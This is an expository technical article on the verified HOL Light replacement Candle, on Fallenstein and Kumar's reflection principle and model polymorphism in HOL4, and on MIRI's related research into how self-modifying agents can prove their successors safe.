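| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 | 9.5 | 4,203 | 791 |
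| 1,000 steps of Conway's Game of Life on a 100 × 100 grid | 8.0 | 568 | 14,623 | 1,466 |

On the Game of Life, Candle was about 70 times as fast as HOL4 and 1,800 times as fast as HOL Light. The comparison used only tools that go through the kernel, which put the other provers at a disadvantage. The tests left out Isabelle's most popular tools for fast computation, which bypass the kernel. Including those tools would test speed better, but they require more trust. A nonsensical Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a feature of this kind.

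Abrahamsson and colleagues then copied the function into the kernel of HOL4. They also wrote a tool, outside the kernel, that translates ordinary HOL4 functions into the sublanguage and proves the translation correct. With it, HOL4 evaluates large parts of the CakeML compiler about ten times as fast as before. This evaluation is the slow step in proof-grounded bootstrapping.

The copy in HOL4 has no proof of its own. It is written in Standard ML and differs from the original in a few small ways. For example, HOL4 represents numbers with the digits 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. Anyone who now uses this function to compile Candle or any other program inside HOL4 is also trusting the copy.

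### Candle as a replacement for HOL Light

Candle accepts the same OCaml syntax as HOL Light, and a simple interactive proof looks nearly the same in both. In 2022 it ran most of the files that HOL Light loads at startup and many from its libraries. The CakeML project currently describes Candle as supporting "much (but not all)" of HOL Light's base. Candle lacks the help system, the searchable database of theorems, the automatic prover metis and HOL Light's own tool for computation.

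Most scripts that consist of tactic proofs work without changes. Scripts with more programming may not, because CakeML lacks some OCaml features, such as a comparison function that works for all types. CakeML also lacks a test of whether two values are at the same memory address, which HOL Light uses to avoid unnecessary work. Candle's version always returns false, which is safe but means Candle does the extra work.

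The measurements above cover only computation. Candle compiles the user's code to machine code, whereas most HOL Light users run theirs in OCaml's interactive system, which interprets bytecode. This should help Candle with long-running tactics, but the 2022 paper has no timings for ordinary proofs.

The project seems stable rather than fast-moving. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) again report soundness down to the machine code in *Candle*, the extended version of their paper. CakeML's list of publications has several entries from 2026, including one on a verified Scheme compiler, but the latest on Candle are the two journal articles from 2025.

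### A prover verified by its relative

HOL4 and HOL Light have different inference rules, but proofs can be translated from one to the other. So HOL4 has verified a prover for essentially its own logic, though not HOL4 itself. As with Milawa, a bug in HOL4 or the system that runs it could have made HOL4 accept a false theorem.

Kumar proposes having the verified prover check its own correctness proof. This would mean exporting the whole proof from HOL4 in the OpenTheory format and replaying it in the verified prover. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, since the end-to-end theorem is only about which formulas are derivable. Kumar expected the exported proof to be several hundred gigabytes and very slow to produce and check. A program like Abrahamsson's proof checker could read it.

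A successful replay would reduce the reliance on HOL4, though it would not settle whether Candle is correct. A false theorem about Candle would have to get past both HOL4's kernel, which is written in Standard ML and runs on an unverified system, and Candle's kernel, which is compiled by CakeML. The two kernels are not fully independent, since both belong to the HOL family and Myreen and Kumar have worked on Candle and on tools for HOL4.

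Unlike Milawa, Candle also cannot replace its own kernel while it runs. Abrahamsson knows of no LCF-style prover that can. When the developers added the function for computation, they extended the proof in HOL4 and compiled a new Candle, without using the old one to approve it.

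## From provable to true in HOL4: the reflection principle of Fallenstein and Kumar

The end-to-end theorem for Candle and the soundness theorem for inner HOL are both about an inner formula ⌜φ⌝, whose meaning in a model is a member of the universe of sets μ. Neither theorem yields φ itself, the HOL4 formula about HOL4's own numbers and functions, which a user could apply in another proof.

Fallenstein and Kumar closed this gap in 2015. For a given formula φ, their tool produces a HOL4 theorem of the form

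if T |- ⌜φ⌝, then φ,

with a hypothesis that a very large type exists. T is an inner theory containing the definitions that φ uses, and T |- ⌜φ⌝ means that inner HOL derives ⌜φ⌝ from T without further assumptions. The theorem is a reflection principle. Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where research on self-trusting systems had been mostly on paper. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein thought that theory alone might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie.

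### One theorem for each formula

The tool does not produce a single theorem covering every φ. In the principle, ⌜φ⌝ is data and φ is an assertion, and no HOL4 function can turn the data back into the assertion for every formula, because Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent system of ordinary strength cannot define truth for all of its own formulas.

Logicians distinguish local reflection principles, which each concern one formula, from global ones, which cover a whole class of formulas and require a definition of truth for that class (*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, 2020). The soundness theorem for inner HOL is global, but it concerns truth in models built from members of μ. The theorems of Fallenstein and Kumar are local, and an ML program outside HOL4's kernel proves each new one on request.

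### A model that matches HOL4

By soundness, if T |- ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of T. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model of T, the reflective model, in which ⌜φ⌝ is true exactly when φ holds. So if T |- ⌜φ⌝, then φ holds.

Most models of T would not work. For example, if the only axiom about a constant c is c > 3, then c can have different values in different models, so a formula about c can be true in a model and false of HOL4's c. The reflective model must therefore interpret ⌜c⌝ as the value c has in HOL4.

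Getting from φ to ⌜φ⌝ is easy. An ML function goes through the structure of the formula and builds the corresponding tree. For example, if Suc is the function that adds one, it turns Suc x into

Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num),

where Num is the inner type of natural numbers. The meaning of the tree depends on three further things:

- The signature s lists the constants with their types, and the type operators with the number of arguments each takes (one for list, none for num).
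- The interpretation i assigns sets to types and values to constants.
- The valuation v assigns values to variables.

Let meaning s i v t be the member of μ that the inner term t denotes. Fallenstein and Kumar needed to equate the meaning of ⌜Suc x⌝ with Suc x. But the meaning is a set and Suc x is a number, so they first had to represent numbers as sets.

### Copying types into μ

They defined a function to_inner, which takes an object of some outer type α to the member of μ that represents it. They call such a function f well formed if

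there is a set x in μ such that f is a one-to-one correspondence between all members of α and the elements of x.

If f mapped 0 and 1 to the same set, ⌜0 = 1⌝ would be true in the model. If x had an extra element that represented no number, an inner formula such as "there is an n such that…" could be true only because of that element, even though the outer formula was false.

It does not matter which set represents which number. HOL's choice operator ε picks an arbitrary well-formed function:

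to_inner ty = tag ty ∘ (εf. f is well formed).

The function tag ty marks each set with the inner type ty, so that different types never share a representation. The reason involves polymorphic constants and is discussed below. If α is too large to fit into any set in μ, no well-formed function exists, and ε returns one that is not well formed. Theorems that mention to_inner therefore assume that it is well formed at the types in question.

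Booleans and functions need separate treatment, because the semantics of inner HOL fixes the sets that these types denote. A Boolean simply becomes the set True or the set False. Suppose ina and inb are the representing functions for the types α and β. Then an outer function f of type α → β becomes the set-theoretic function

fun_to_inner ina inb f, which takes a to inb (f (ina⁻¹ a)).

It decodes a into an outer object, applies f and encodes the result. "Not", for example, becomes a set of two pairs that takes True to False and False to True.

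### The certificate theorem for Suc x

With to_inner in place, the equation for Suc x is

meaning s i v ⌜Suc x⌝ = to_inner Num (Suc x).

The left side is the meaning of a tree, and the right side is the set that represents an outer number. The algorithm proves the equation from the leaves of the tree upwards:

1. ⌜x⌝ is a variable, so its meaning is whatever v assigns to it. The algorithm adds the hypothesis that this is to_inner Num x.
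2. ⌜Suc⌝ is a constant, so its meaning comes from i. The algorithm adds the hypothesis that this is fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) (to_inner Num) Suc.
3. For the application, the algorithm uses a general theorem: if ⌜f⌝ means fun_to_inner ina inb f, ⌜a⌝ means ina a, and both ina and inb are well formed, then ⌜f a⌝ means inb (f a). This holds because the set-theoretic function decodes ina a back to a, which is possible only if ina is one-to-one.
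4. Taking Suc for f and x for a gives the equation.

A larger formula needs more steps of the same kinds. For λ-terms the algorithm also needs the sets that the types denote, which it determines by a similar recursion over types.

The finished certificate theorem has five groups of hypotheses:

| Hypotheses about | In the theorem for Suc x |
|---|---|
| The universe | The membership relation mem satisfies the set-theory axioms, and s and i meet some basic conditions, such as giving equality its usual type |
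| Representation | to_inner is well formed at Num |
| The signature | "Suc" has type Num → Num, and "num" takes no arguments |
| The interpretation | "num" denotes the set of all representations of numbers, and "Suc" denotes the representation of Suc |
| The valuation | "x" denotes the representation of x |

There is no representation hypothesis for Booleans or functions, because Fallenstein and Kumar proved once and for all that their representations are well formed.

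The method closely resembles the translator from HOL functions to CakeML that Candle's developers used. Myreen and Owens (2014), in *Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into pure and stateful ML*, also build certificate theorems from the leaves up. In one example, they use the certificate theorem to prove that a CakeML program sorts correctly, given a proof that the HOL function it was made from does. Similarly, the certificate theorem for φ can be used to infer the outer formula from the truth of the inner one.

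### Replaying the definitions

The certificate theorem is useful only if some s, i and v satisfy its hypotheses. The second stage of the tool constructs them.

HOL4 keeps track of its definitions, but its theorems do not normally include them. The user therefore has to supply an inner context, with the tool's help. This context is a list of updates that introduces each necessary type and constant in turn, and it determines the signature s.

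To construct i, the tool starts from a model that exists by the soundness results for inner HOL. It then changes the model so that the constants and types in φ have their outer meanings. For example, for the update that defines ⌜Suc⌝, it makes ⌜Suc⌝ denote the representation of HOL4's Suc.

Such a change could make one of the theory's axioms false, and then the result would not be a model and soundness would not apply to it. The constant c shows why this does not happen. The inner theory has the axiom ⌜c > 3⌝, and the tool changes ⌜c⌝ to denote the representation of HOL4's c. The tool runs the certificate algorithm on the axiom and gets a theorem that ⌜c > 3⌝ denotes the representation of the truth value of c > 3. That truth value is true because c > 3 is a theorem of HOL4. So the axioms of a replayed definition hold in the model because the corresponding statements are theorems of HOL4.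 The tool does not accept contexts with arbitrary new axioms, which may be false.

The hypotheses about representation also follow from the definitions. A defined type corresponds to part of an existing type, so if the existing type fits into a set in μ, the new one does too, by the axiom of separation. For example, the natural numbers are defined from the individuals, so to_inner is well formed at Num if it is well formed at ind. The only hypotheses left are the one for ind and one for each type variable in φ.

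The starting model also had to change so that ⌜ind⌝ denotes a copy of HOL4's own type of individuals and the inner choice operator makes the same choices as the outer one at the types that φ involves. Fallenstein and Kumar proved that a model exists for any finite number of such constraints on choice. The tool constructs the valuation v in a similar way, by adjusting an arbitrary valuation at the variables that occur in φ. The whole program has about 1,800 lines of ML, with another 1,000 lines of proof script about these adjusted interpretations.

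### Polymorphic constants

According to MIRI, several of the difficulties had not been obvious from the earlier theoretical work, and the most important came from HOL's polymorphism. The function length, for example, has type α list → num, so HOL4 can apply it to lists of numbers, lists of Booleans, lists of lists of numbers and so on. In the semantics that Kumar and colleagues gave inner HOL, the interpretation i takes the name of a constant and the sets that its type variables denote, so i has to assign a value to "length" for every set x that α might denote.

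That value should represent HOL4's length function on lists of numbers if x is the copy of the natural numbers, and on lists of Booleans if x is the copy of bool. A single HOL definition cannot cover every type α at once, because a formula cannot quantify over types. A definition can mention to_inner at only finitely many types, and there are infinitely many.

Fallenstein and Kumar noticed that the tool only has to handle the constants that occur in a given formula φ. There are finitely many of these, each at finitely many types. The tool changes the interpretation only at those instances, so the resulting model depends on φ.

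For this to work, the interpretation has to tell the instances apart, which is why to_inner tags its results. If two outer types, A and B, had the same copy x in μ, the interpretation would have to give the choice operator one value for x. But when no object has the requested property, HOL4's choice operator returns an arbitrary member of the type, and the members it returns at A and at B could correspond to different elements of x. No single value would then be right for both types. The tags prevent this by making the copies of A and B different sets.

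### Why μ cannot be copied into itself

The formula φ may not mention μ or any type that depends on it. To copy μ, the tool would need a well-formed function f at μ, a one-to-one correspondence between all members of μ and the elements of some set x in μ. This is impossible:

1. By the axiom of separation, μ contains a set d whose elements are exactly those f(a) in x for which f(a) is not an element of a.
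2. Since d is itself a member of μ, f(d) is an element of x.
3. By the definition of d, f(d) is an element of d if and only if f(d) is not an element of d, which is a contradiction.

This is Georg Cantor's argument that a set always has more subsets than members. Benzmüller and Kirchner proved in Isabelle/HOL that their universe is limited in the same way, containing copies of all the types of their inner logic but no copy of itself.

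The restriction excludes some interesting formulas, such as the soundness theorem for inner HOL. That theorem is about a universe μ and its membership relation, so the tool cannot reflect it using the same μ.

### Strongly inaccessible cardinals

The remaining hypotheses are that mem satisfies five axioms of set theory and that ind fits into a set in μ. To show that these axioms are not unusual, Fallenstein and Kumar derived them from a standard assumption in set theory, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

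A cardinal is the size of a set, and HOL4 can represent it by any set X of that size. Write x ≺ X if x is smaller than X, meaning that there is a one-to-one map from x into X but none from X into x. The set X is strongly inaccessible if it has three properties:

- Uncountable: there is no one-to-one map from X into the natural numbers.
- Strong limit: if x ⊆ X and x ≺ X, then P(x) ≺ X, where P(x) is the set of all subsets of x.
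- Regular: if x ⊆ X and x ≺ X, and f assigns to each a in x a subset f(a) ⊆ X with f(a) ≺ X, then the union of all the sets f(a) is also smaller than X.

The set ℕ of natural numbers has the second and third properties, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and a finite union of finite sets is finite, but it is countable. The set of real numbers is uncountable but not a strong limit, since there are as many real numbers as sets of natural numbers. The union of ℕ, P(ℕ), P(P(ℕ)) and so on is an uncountable strong limit, and a type of this size is enough for Harrison's axiom I. But it is not regular, because it is a union of countably many smaller sets. A strongly inaccessible cardinal cannot be reached from smaller sets by any of these operations. Ordinary set theory cannot prove that one exists, because the sets below it form a model of ordinary set theory, so the theory would be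 proving its own consistency.

Let U(μ) be the set of all members of μ. The reduction theorem is that if U(μ) is strongly inaccessible, there is a relation mem on μ such that

- mem satisfies the five axioms,
- some member of μ is an infinite set, and
- for every s ≺ U(μ), there is a set in μ whose elements are exactly the members of s.

The main lemma is that a strongly inaccessible set has exactly as many members as it has subsets smaller than itself. The members of μ can therefore be paired one-to-one with the subsets smaller than μ, and mem a x is defined to mean that a belongs to the subset paired with x. The model in which natural numbers encode finite sets by their binary digits works the same way, with "finite" in place of "smaller than μ".

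The axioms then follow from the definition. Two sets with the same elements are equal because the pairing is one-to-one. Separation holds because any part of a small subset is small, and unordered pairs exist because a set of two objects is small. The power set axiom depends on μ being a strong limit, and the union axiom depends on μ being regular. An infinite set exists because μ is uncountable, so ℕ is small.

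Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than necessary. Benzmüller and Kirchner show by how much, at least for a version of HOL without type variables. In their model, every type denotes a set that can be reached from the natural numbers in finitely many power-set steps. Zermelo's set theory provides all of these sets without the later axiom of replacement. So a sceptic who wants to apply the reflection principle once has to accept a larger infinity than the argument requires. The advantage of the assumption is that it is a single condition that set theorists have studied extensively.

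### The finished theorem

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is a predicate Safe t v. In their later application, t counts updates to a system and v is a version of the system. Here they let Safe t v mean v ≠ Suc t, so "for all t, Safe t 0" is the statement that 0 is not the successor of any number. Call this statement φ. The reflection principle for φ takes four steps:

1. The certificate theorem is that the meaning of ⌜φ⌝ in the reflective model is the representation of φ's truth value.
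2. By soundness, if T |- ⌜φ⌝, this meaning is True.
3. The representation of a truth value is True only if the truth value is true, so φ holds.
4. The reduction theorem supplies a suitable mem, and the hypotheses about set theory disappear. The hypothesis about ind becomes U(ind) ≺ U(μ), because every collection smaller than μ is now a set in μ.

The result is

if U(μ) is strongly inaccessible and U(ind) ≺ U(μ), then T |- ⌜for all t, Safe t 0⌝ implies that for all t, Safe t 0.

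If φ contains a type variable α, the theorem also has the hypothesis U(α) ≺ U(μ). A large enough μ satisfies it, unless α is μ itself.

For v = 0 the theorem adds nothing new, since HOL4 can easily prove that 0 is not a successor. The case v = 1 is more interesting. "For all t, 1 ≠ Suc t" is false because 1 = Suc 0, but the tool produces a reflection principle for it anyway:

if U(μ) is strongly inaccessible and U(ind) ≺ U(μ), then T |- ⌜for all t, Safe t 1⌝ implies that for all t, Safe t 1.

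The conclusion is false, so the theorem shows only that inner HOL cannot prove the formula. HOL4 could not prove even this without the large type. Inner HOL proves that 1 = Suc 0, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the formula. Showing that the formula is unprovable therefore proves that inner HOL is consistent, and Gödel's theorem prevents HOL4 from proving that on its own.

Löb's theorem does not conflict with any of this, because HOL4 proves the implication only under a hypothesis that it cannot itself establish.

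### Every number v at once

The tool can produce one theorem for v = 0, another for v = 1 and so on. To cover all values of v in a single theorem, Fallenstein and Kumar use what logicians call a uniform reflection principle:

under the same hypotheses, for every number v, if T |- ⌜for all t, Safe t v̲⌝, then for all t, Safe t v.

Here v̲ is the inner numeral for the value of v, such as ⌜Suc 0⌝ when v is 1. Since v is a variable of outer HOL, the inner formula contains a different numeral for each value of v, not v itself. The condition therefore requires only an inner HOL proof about the particular number in question, not one about all numbers.

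To build these formulas, Fallenstein and Kumar defined a HOL4 function, quote, that maps a number to its inner numeral. They put quote v into the tree for the formula where the variable would otherwise go. The tree then depends on v, so a single theorem can cover the trees for every v.

They also had to prove that the numeral for v means the representation of v. This follows by induction. It holds for 0, and if it holds for v, then the argument for ⌜Suc x⌝ shows that it holds for v + 1.

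If Safe t v is v ≠ Suc t, the formula is false for every v above 0, because v is the successor of v − 1. The uniform principle therefore shows that inner HOL cannot prove the formula for any such v.

The uniform principle covers infinitely many formulas, but they all come from one predicate, so it is still not global. The tool has to run again for each new predicate.

### When the principle is useful

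Someone who has an inner proof of ⌜φ⌝ can translate it into HOL4 step by step and obtain φ without a reflection principle or any hypothesis about large types. The principle is useful when someone can show that a proof exists but does not have it. Candle, for example, discards its proof steps, but its end-to-end theorem guarantees that they existed. The reflection principle would then give φ, provided the principle was proved for the same theory. An agent considering a successor is in a more extreme position, because the successor has not found its proofs yet.

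Fallenstein and Kumar also suggest using their approach for an extensible version of HOL, in which users could replace the proof checker as they can in Milawa. Milawa's fidelity claim requires that whatever a new checker accepts is provable by the original rules. With a reflective model, the requirement could instead be that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would allow it to accept true formulas that the original rules cannot prove. Fallenstein and Kumar leave comparing the two requirements to future work.

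The tool was slow on large examples. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, report that its running time grows faster than linearly with the number of definitions. They had tried it on statements about simulated agents, which require defining the agents' world, their goals and the reflection machinery itself inside inner HOL. They partly remedied the slowness with a second library that introduces as many of the definitions as possible as axioms of the inner theory.

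## Model polymorphism: using the reflection principle more than once

Fallenstein and Kumar use the example of an operating system to explain why anyone would want a reflection principle, and why the one-step principle is sometimes not enough. The system must never overwrite a certain file, but it can replace itself with a new version. It is safe only if its replacement mechanism, the code that decides whether to install a new version, never installs an unsafe one.

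### When the replacement mechanism never changes

A simple replacement mechanism installs a new version v only if there is an inner HOL proof that v is safe until its next replacement. The program text of v must also contain either exactly the same mechanism, including the proof checker, or no replacement mechanism at all.

To verify this system in HOL4, its designers prove that the original version is safe until its first replacement and that the proof checker is faithful. The reflection principle does the rest:

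1. Suppose the current version installs v. The checker accepted a proof of ⌜v is safe until its next replacement⌝.
2. The checker is faithful, so inner HOL does prove this formula.
3. By the reflection principle, v is safe until its next replacement.
4. Since v has the same mechanism, the argument applies again to whatever v installs.

The uniform reflection principle covers every v at once, so the designers need the assumption about a strongly inaccessible cardinal for only one theorem, which they prove before the system first runs. The proofs that accompany later versions don't need that assumption, because each is only about what one program does before it is next replaced.

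The drawback is that nobody can ever improve the mechanism. For example, users could not install a faster proof checker, as they can in Milawa.

### When new versions may change it

A more general mechanism requires a proof that v is safe as a whole, including everything that v's own replacement mechanism might install later. It no longer compares program texts.

Whoever proves this about v will want to argue that v installs a further version w only if there is a proof that w is safe, and that w is therefore safe. The last step uses a reflection principle, this time inside inner HOL. The one-step principle isn't available there because it applies to proofs from the ordinary axioms of HOL, whereas the argument about w also needs a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

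One might try to make the missing assumption part of the formula, so that φ is "if U(μ) is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". But φ then mentions μ, and the tool cannot copy μ into itself. It would produce a theorem with the impossible hypothesis U(μ) ≺ U(μ). Using a different type variable ν avoids this. The result, leaving out the conditions on ind, is:

if U(μ) and U(ν) are strongly inaccessible and U(ν) ≺ U(μ), then T |- ⌜if U(ν) is strongly inaccessible, then ψ⌝ implies ψ.

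The inner proof can now use one inaccessible cardinal, but the outer theorem needs two. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the outer logic must always assume more than the inner one.

### A tower of cardinals

Fallenstein and Kumar turned the number of cardinals into a variable. They defined a predicate LCA (for large-cardinal assumption) by recursion:

- LCA 0 P holds if P is at least as large as ind.
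- LCA (t + 1) P holds if P is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset Q for which LCA t Q holds.

So LCA 2 P means that P is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller strongly inaccessible set, which contains a still smaller set at least as large as ind. Below, LCA t is short for LCA t U(μ).

The trick with ν generalises to each particular number t. If inner HOL proves ⌜LCA t → φ⌝, then LCA (t + 1) → φ. A system could use this directly by accepting proofs that assume 99 cardinals, its successor could accept proofs that assume 98, and so on. Kumar and Fallenstein call this arrangement descending trust. The designers must choose the starting number in advance, and the chain ends when that number reaches zero.

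The theorem that Fallenstein and Kumar use instead has a single inner formula about all t:

for every v, if T |- ⌜for all t, LCA t → Safe t v̲⌝, then for all t, LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v.

As before, v̲ is the inner numeral for v. Safe can be any predicate of two numbers that contains no type variables. To see why the theorem holds, fix a number t and assume LCA (t + 1).

1. Since U(μ) is strongly inaccessible, μ can serve as a universe of sets.
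2. U(μ) has a smaller subset Q for which LCA t Q holds. Because Q is smaller than U(μ), some set in the universe has exactly the members of Q as its elements.
3. There is therefore a reflective model in which the inner type variable ⌜μ⌝ denotes that set and the inner variable ⌜t⌝ denotes t. In this model ⌜LCA t⌝ is true.
4. By soundness, the formula that inner HOL proved is also true in this model, so ⌜Safe t v̲⌝ is true.
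5. The model is reflective, so Safe t v holds in outer HOL.

The model can be slightly different for each t, which Fallenstein and Kumar say is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from. One inner proof works in all these models, much as one polymorphic function, such as length, works on lists of every type.

### Each version meets its own standard

Let Safe t v mean that v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v covers only what v does before it installs anything. Safe (t + 1) v holds if Safe 0 v holds and every version that v would install satisfies Safe t.

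The original version, v0, installs v only if there is an inner HOL proof of

⌜for all t, LCA t → Safe t v̲⌝.

The designers can prove the corresponding formula about v0 itself, "for all t, LCA t → Safe t v0", by considering two cases:

- If t = 0, the formula requires Safe 0 v0. The designers prove this by ordinary program verification.
- If t = n + 1, assume LCA (n + 1) and let v be any version that v0 would install. The mechanism accepted a proof, so inner HOL proves ⌜for all t, LCA t → Safe t v̲⌝. The iterable theorem gives LCA (n + 1) → Safe n v, and so Safe n v. Since v was arbitrary, Safe (n + 1) v0 holds.

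The proof does not use induction. It needs no assumption beyond the LCA in the formula, because HOL4 proves the iterable theorem outright. Inner HOL has the same rules, so it can in principle prove its own copy of the theorem and carry out the same argument about a new version. A version with a general replacement mechanism can therefore approve another version with such a mechanism, under the same standard for approval.

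Each update uses up one cardinal. Suppose LCA 2 holds and v0 installs v1, which later installs v2. By the iterable theorem with t = 1, v0's check on v1 guarantees Safe 1 v1, which means that v1 is safe and so is anything it installs, up to the next update. The proof of Safe 1 v1 can assume only LCA 1, because justifying v0's trust in that proof uses one cardinal. With LCA 1 and the iterable theorem for t = 0, v1's author can show that any v2 that passes v1's check satisfies Safe 0 v2. The proof of Safe 0 v2, which covers v2's behaviour before a further update, can assume only LCA 0 and needs no reflection principle. If only LCA 1 holds to begin with, the same reasoning covers v0 and v1 but not v2.

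The system does not count updates while it runs. The number t appears only in the proofs, which hold for every t, so v0 does not depend on how many versions follow it.

### Why the countdown is necessary

Löb's theorem rules out having the simpler LCA t in the theorem's conclusion instead of LCA (t + 1). A puzzle in Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) shows what would go wrong otherwise.

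An agent wants a button to be pressed eventually, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and it does nothing only if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. If the agent fully trusts proofs by its future self, it can reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

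Suppose the agent uses the iterable theorem. Let G be the statement that the button gets pressed eventually. To do nothing, the agent needs a proof of "for all t, LCA t → G". The same reasoning gives it only "for all t, LCA (t + 1) → G", which leaves out the case t = 0. LCA 0 assumes only that μ is at least as large as ind, so the agent would have to prove G more or less from scratch. It therefore cannot justify waiting in this way, and it presses the button.

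The safety of the operating system avoids this problem because a failure would have to happen after some finite number of updates. "Never overwrites the file" can be split into a separate claim for each t. The designers can check the claim for t = 0 directly, but "eventually presses the button" has no such first claim to check.

### Where the idea came from

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares had already discussed ways of getting past the Löbian obstacle. One was a tower of theories that starts with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Each theory adds a reflection principle for the one below it. An agent that starts with the seventh theory can rewrite itself only seven times, which they did not find particularly satisfactory. Another was an infinite sequence of theories, each with a reflection principle for the *next* one, but only for statements of the form "for all l, ψ(k, l)" where a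 program can decide ψ. For example, ψ might mean that the AI has not destroyed the world by time l. An agent using this sequence can keep rewriting itself forever.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares cites this 2014 paper as the peer-reviewed source of model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a later technical report, "Vingean Reflection", which Fallenstein and Soares released in January 2015 (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). The report's title refers to the writer Vernor Vinge and to the principle that one can reason only abstractly about a stronger reasoner.

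In the general form, which Kumar and Fallenstein showed in a 2017 talk, the theory T contains a symbol κ for an unspecified number, and

if 0 < κ, then for all n, Prov(⌜φ(n̲)⌝) → φ(n) with κ − 1 in the place of κ.

If φ(n) is "if n ≤ κ, then action a is safe for n steps", a proof that a successor's action is safe for κ steps lets its predecessor conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The proof cannot depend on the value of κ, so it remains usable as κ decreases. LCA is a way to make this work in HOL, with the height of the tower in the role of κ.

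Fallenstein and Kumar's method requires the cardinals because it builds a new model for each level. The 2014 tower of theories requires a much weaker assumption, since a single strongly inaccessible cardinal is enough to show that every theory in it is consistent.

### The assumption at the top

To conclude that v0 is safe for any number of updates, the designers have to assume LCA t for every t. This requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many smaller ones.

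Fallenstein and Kumar point out that set theory with a Mahlo cardinal provides a model of HOL in which the assumption is true. They describe a Mahlo cardinal as a strongly inaccessible cardinal κ with κ many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. The usual definition is stronger, but this property is more than enough here. They acknowledge that assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists is much stronger than they need, but note that set theorists often make this assumption and that researchers have used it to justify certain definitions in type theory.

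Someone who doubts Mahlo cardinals but accepts a tower of a thousand inaccessible cardinals can still conclude that the system is safe for a thousand updates.

The doubt still matters, because if a tower of height k were contradictory and HOL could prove this, LCA t → Safe t v would be trivially provable for every t ≥ k. The mechanism would accept a version that is safe for the next k − 1 updates and then overwrites the file.

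One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers asked whether any of this was necessary, since adding enough reflection axioms already lets agents build further agents to any finite depth. Soares replied that finite approaches help in a sense but do not address the underlying problem, because the aim was to understand self-trust, not to deploy agents that do arithmetic. The reviewer has a point about actual operating systems, which will never receive a trillion updates. But with descending trust, each version has to accept a weaker set of proofs than the one before, and the designers have to keep track of this. Model polymorphism lets all versions use the same rule.

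### Nuprl's levels

Nuprl, a theorem prover developed at Cornell University, addressed the problem of repeated reflection earlier. Allen, Constable and colleagues (1990), in *The semantics of reflected proof*, studied proofs that can refer to other proofs as data. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, the resulting rule lets a user infer φ from a proof that ⌜φ⌝ is provable. Each use of the rule has a level l and requires that ⌜φ⌝ be provable with the rule used only at levels below l.

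Without levels, the rule would be inconsistent:

1. The system can reason about its own rules, so it can prove that whenever ⌜φ⌝ is provably provable, it is provable. For φ = ⊥, this is Prov(⌜Prov(⌜⊥⌝)⌝) → Prov(⌜⊥⌝).
2. This formula has the form Prov(⌜ψ⌝) → ψ, where ψ is Prov(⌜⊥⌝). By Löb's theorem, the system proves ψ.
3. So the system proves that ⊥ is provable, and the rule allows it to infer ⊥.

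With levels, the "provable" inside the formula in step 1 refers to a lower level than the "provable" outside it, so the formula no longer has the form that Löb's theorem requires.

The levels in Nuprl and the heights in LCA both prevent a system from trusting itself at full strength, but Nuprl has an inference rule, which one can use only after proving that ⌜φ⌝ is provable, whereas Fallenstein and Kumar have an implication, which one can use to reason about a proof that may never exist. The designers of the operating system need the implication because they don't know which versions people will propose, so they reason that *if* somebody finds a proof about v, then v is safe.

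Nuprl's rule also needs no large cardinal assumption. Allen and colleagues showed that every proof with reflected steps reduces to one that uses only the primitive rules, so the rule makes proofs shorter without making anything new provable. By contrast, under the assumption LCA 1, the iterable theorem lets HOL4 prove that inner HOL is consistent, which HOL4 can't prove without an assumption.

Levels of this kind predate Nuprl. Alan Turing (1939) and Solomon Feferman (1962) studied sequences of theories that start with a theory such as Peano arithmetic and repeatedly add a reflection principle for everything so far, continuing through the transfinite ordinals. Later work on Nuprl took a different direction. In *Practical Reflection in Nuprl*, Barzilay, Allen and Constable (2003) reused the prover's own representation of terms instead of building a second copy. They tested this by formalising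 Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable, and the formal proof followed the steps of a paper proof written almost two years before the tools existed.

### The toy agents

Fallenstein and Kumar proved the iterable theorem for an arbitrary predicate Safe, but they did not verify an operating system or any other self-replacing program. An external reviewer noted this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was evaluating MIRI's research. The reviewer wrote that the method might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict, and that HOL seemed to have no executable checker for inner proofs, which a self-updating program would need. The reviewer also considered the paper technically impressive, which made it an exception among the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy had reviewed.

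The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a $36,750 grant for a project led by Kumar. According to Kumar's project summary, the aim was to implement toy agents that reason about their own modifications and to encourage other researchers to build tools for this kind of reasoning.

Kumar and Fallenstein's agents were to live in Botworld, a simulated world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots. The task was to write a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot never gets destroyed. The design, which Fallenstein and Soares had described in 2014, has a small trusted part and a large untrusted part:

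1. The robot runs a default program, which returns a default action and a program to run next.
2. It runs the suggester, a sophisticated program that nobody has verified. The suggester returns another action and program, together with a theorem.
3. The verifier, which is short and simple, checks that the theorem has the correct form. It must state that the suggestion leads to at least as good a result as the default.
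4. If the check succeeds, the robot follows the suggestion. Otherwise it follows the default.

If the suggester proposes a successor with the same design, the suggester's theorem has to cover whatever the successor's own suggester may propose. Model polymorphism is used to handle this case.

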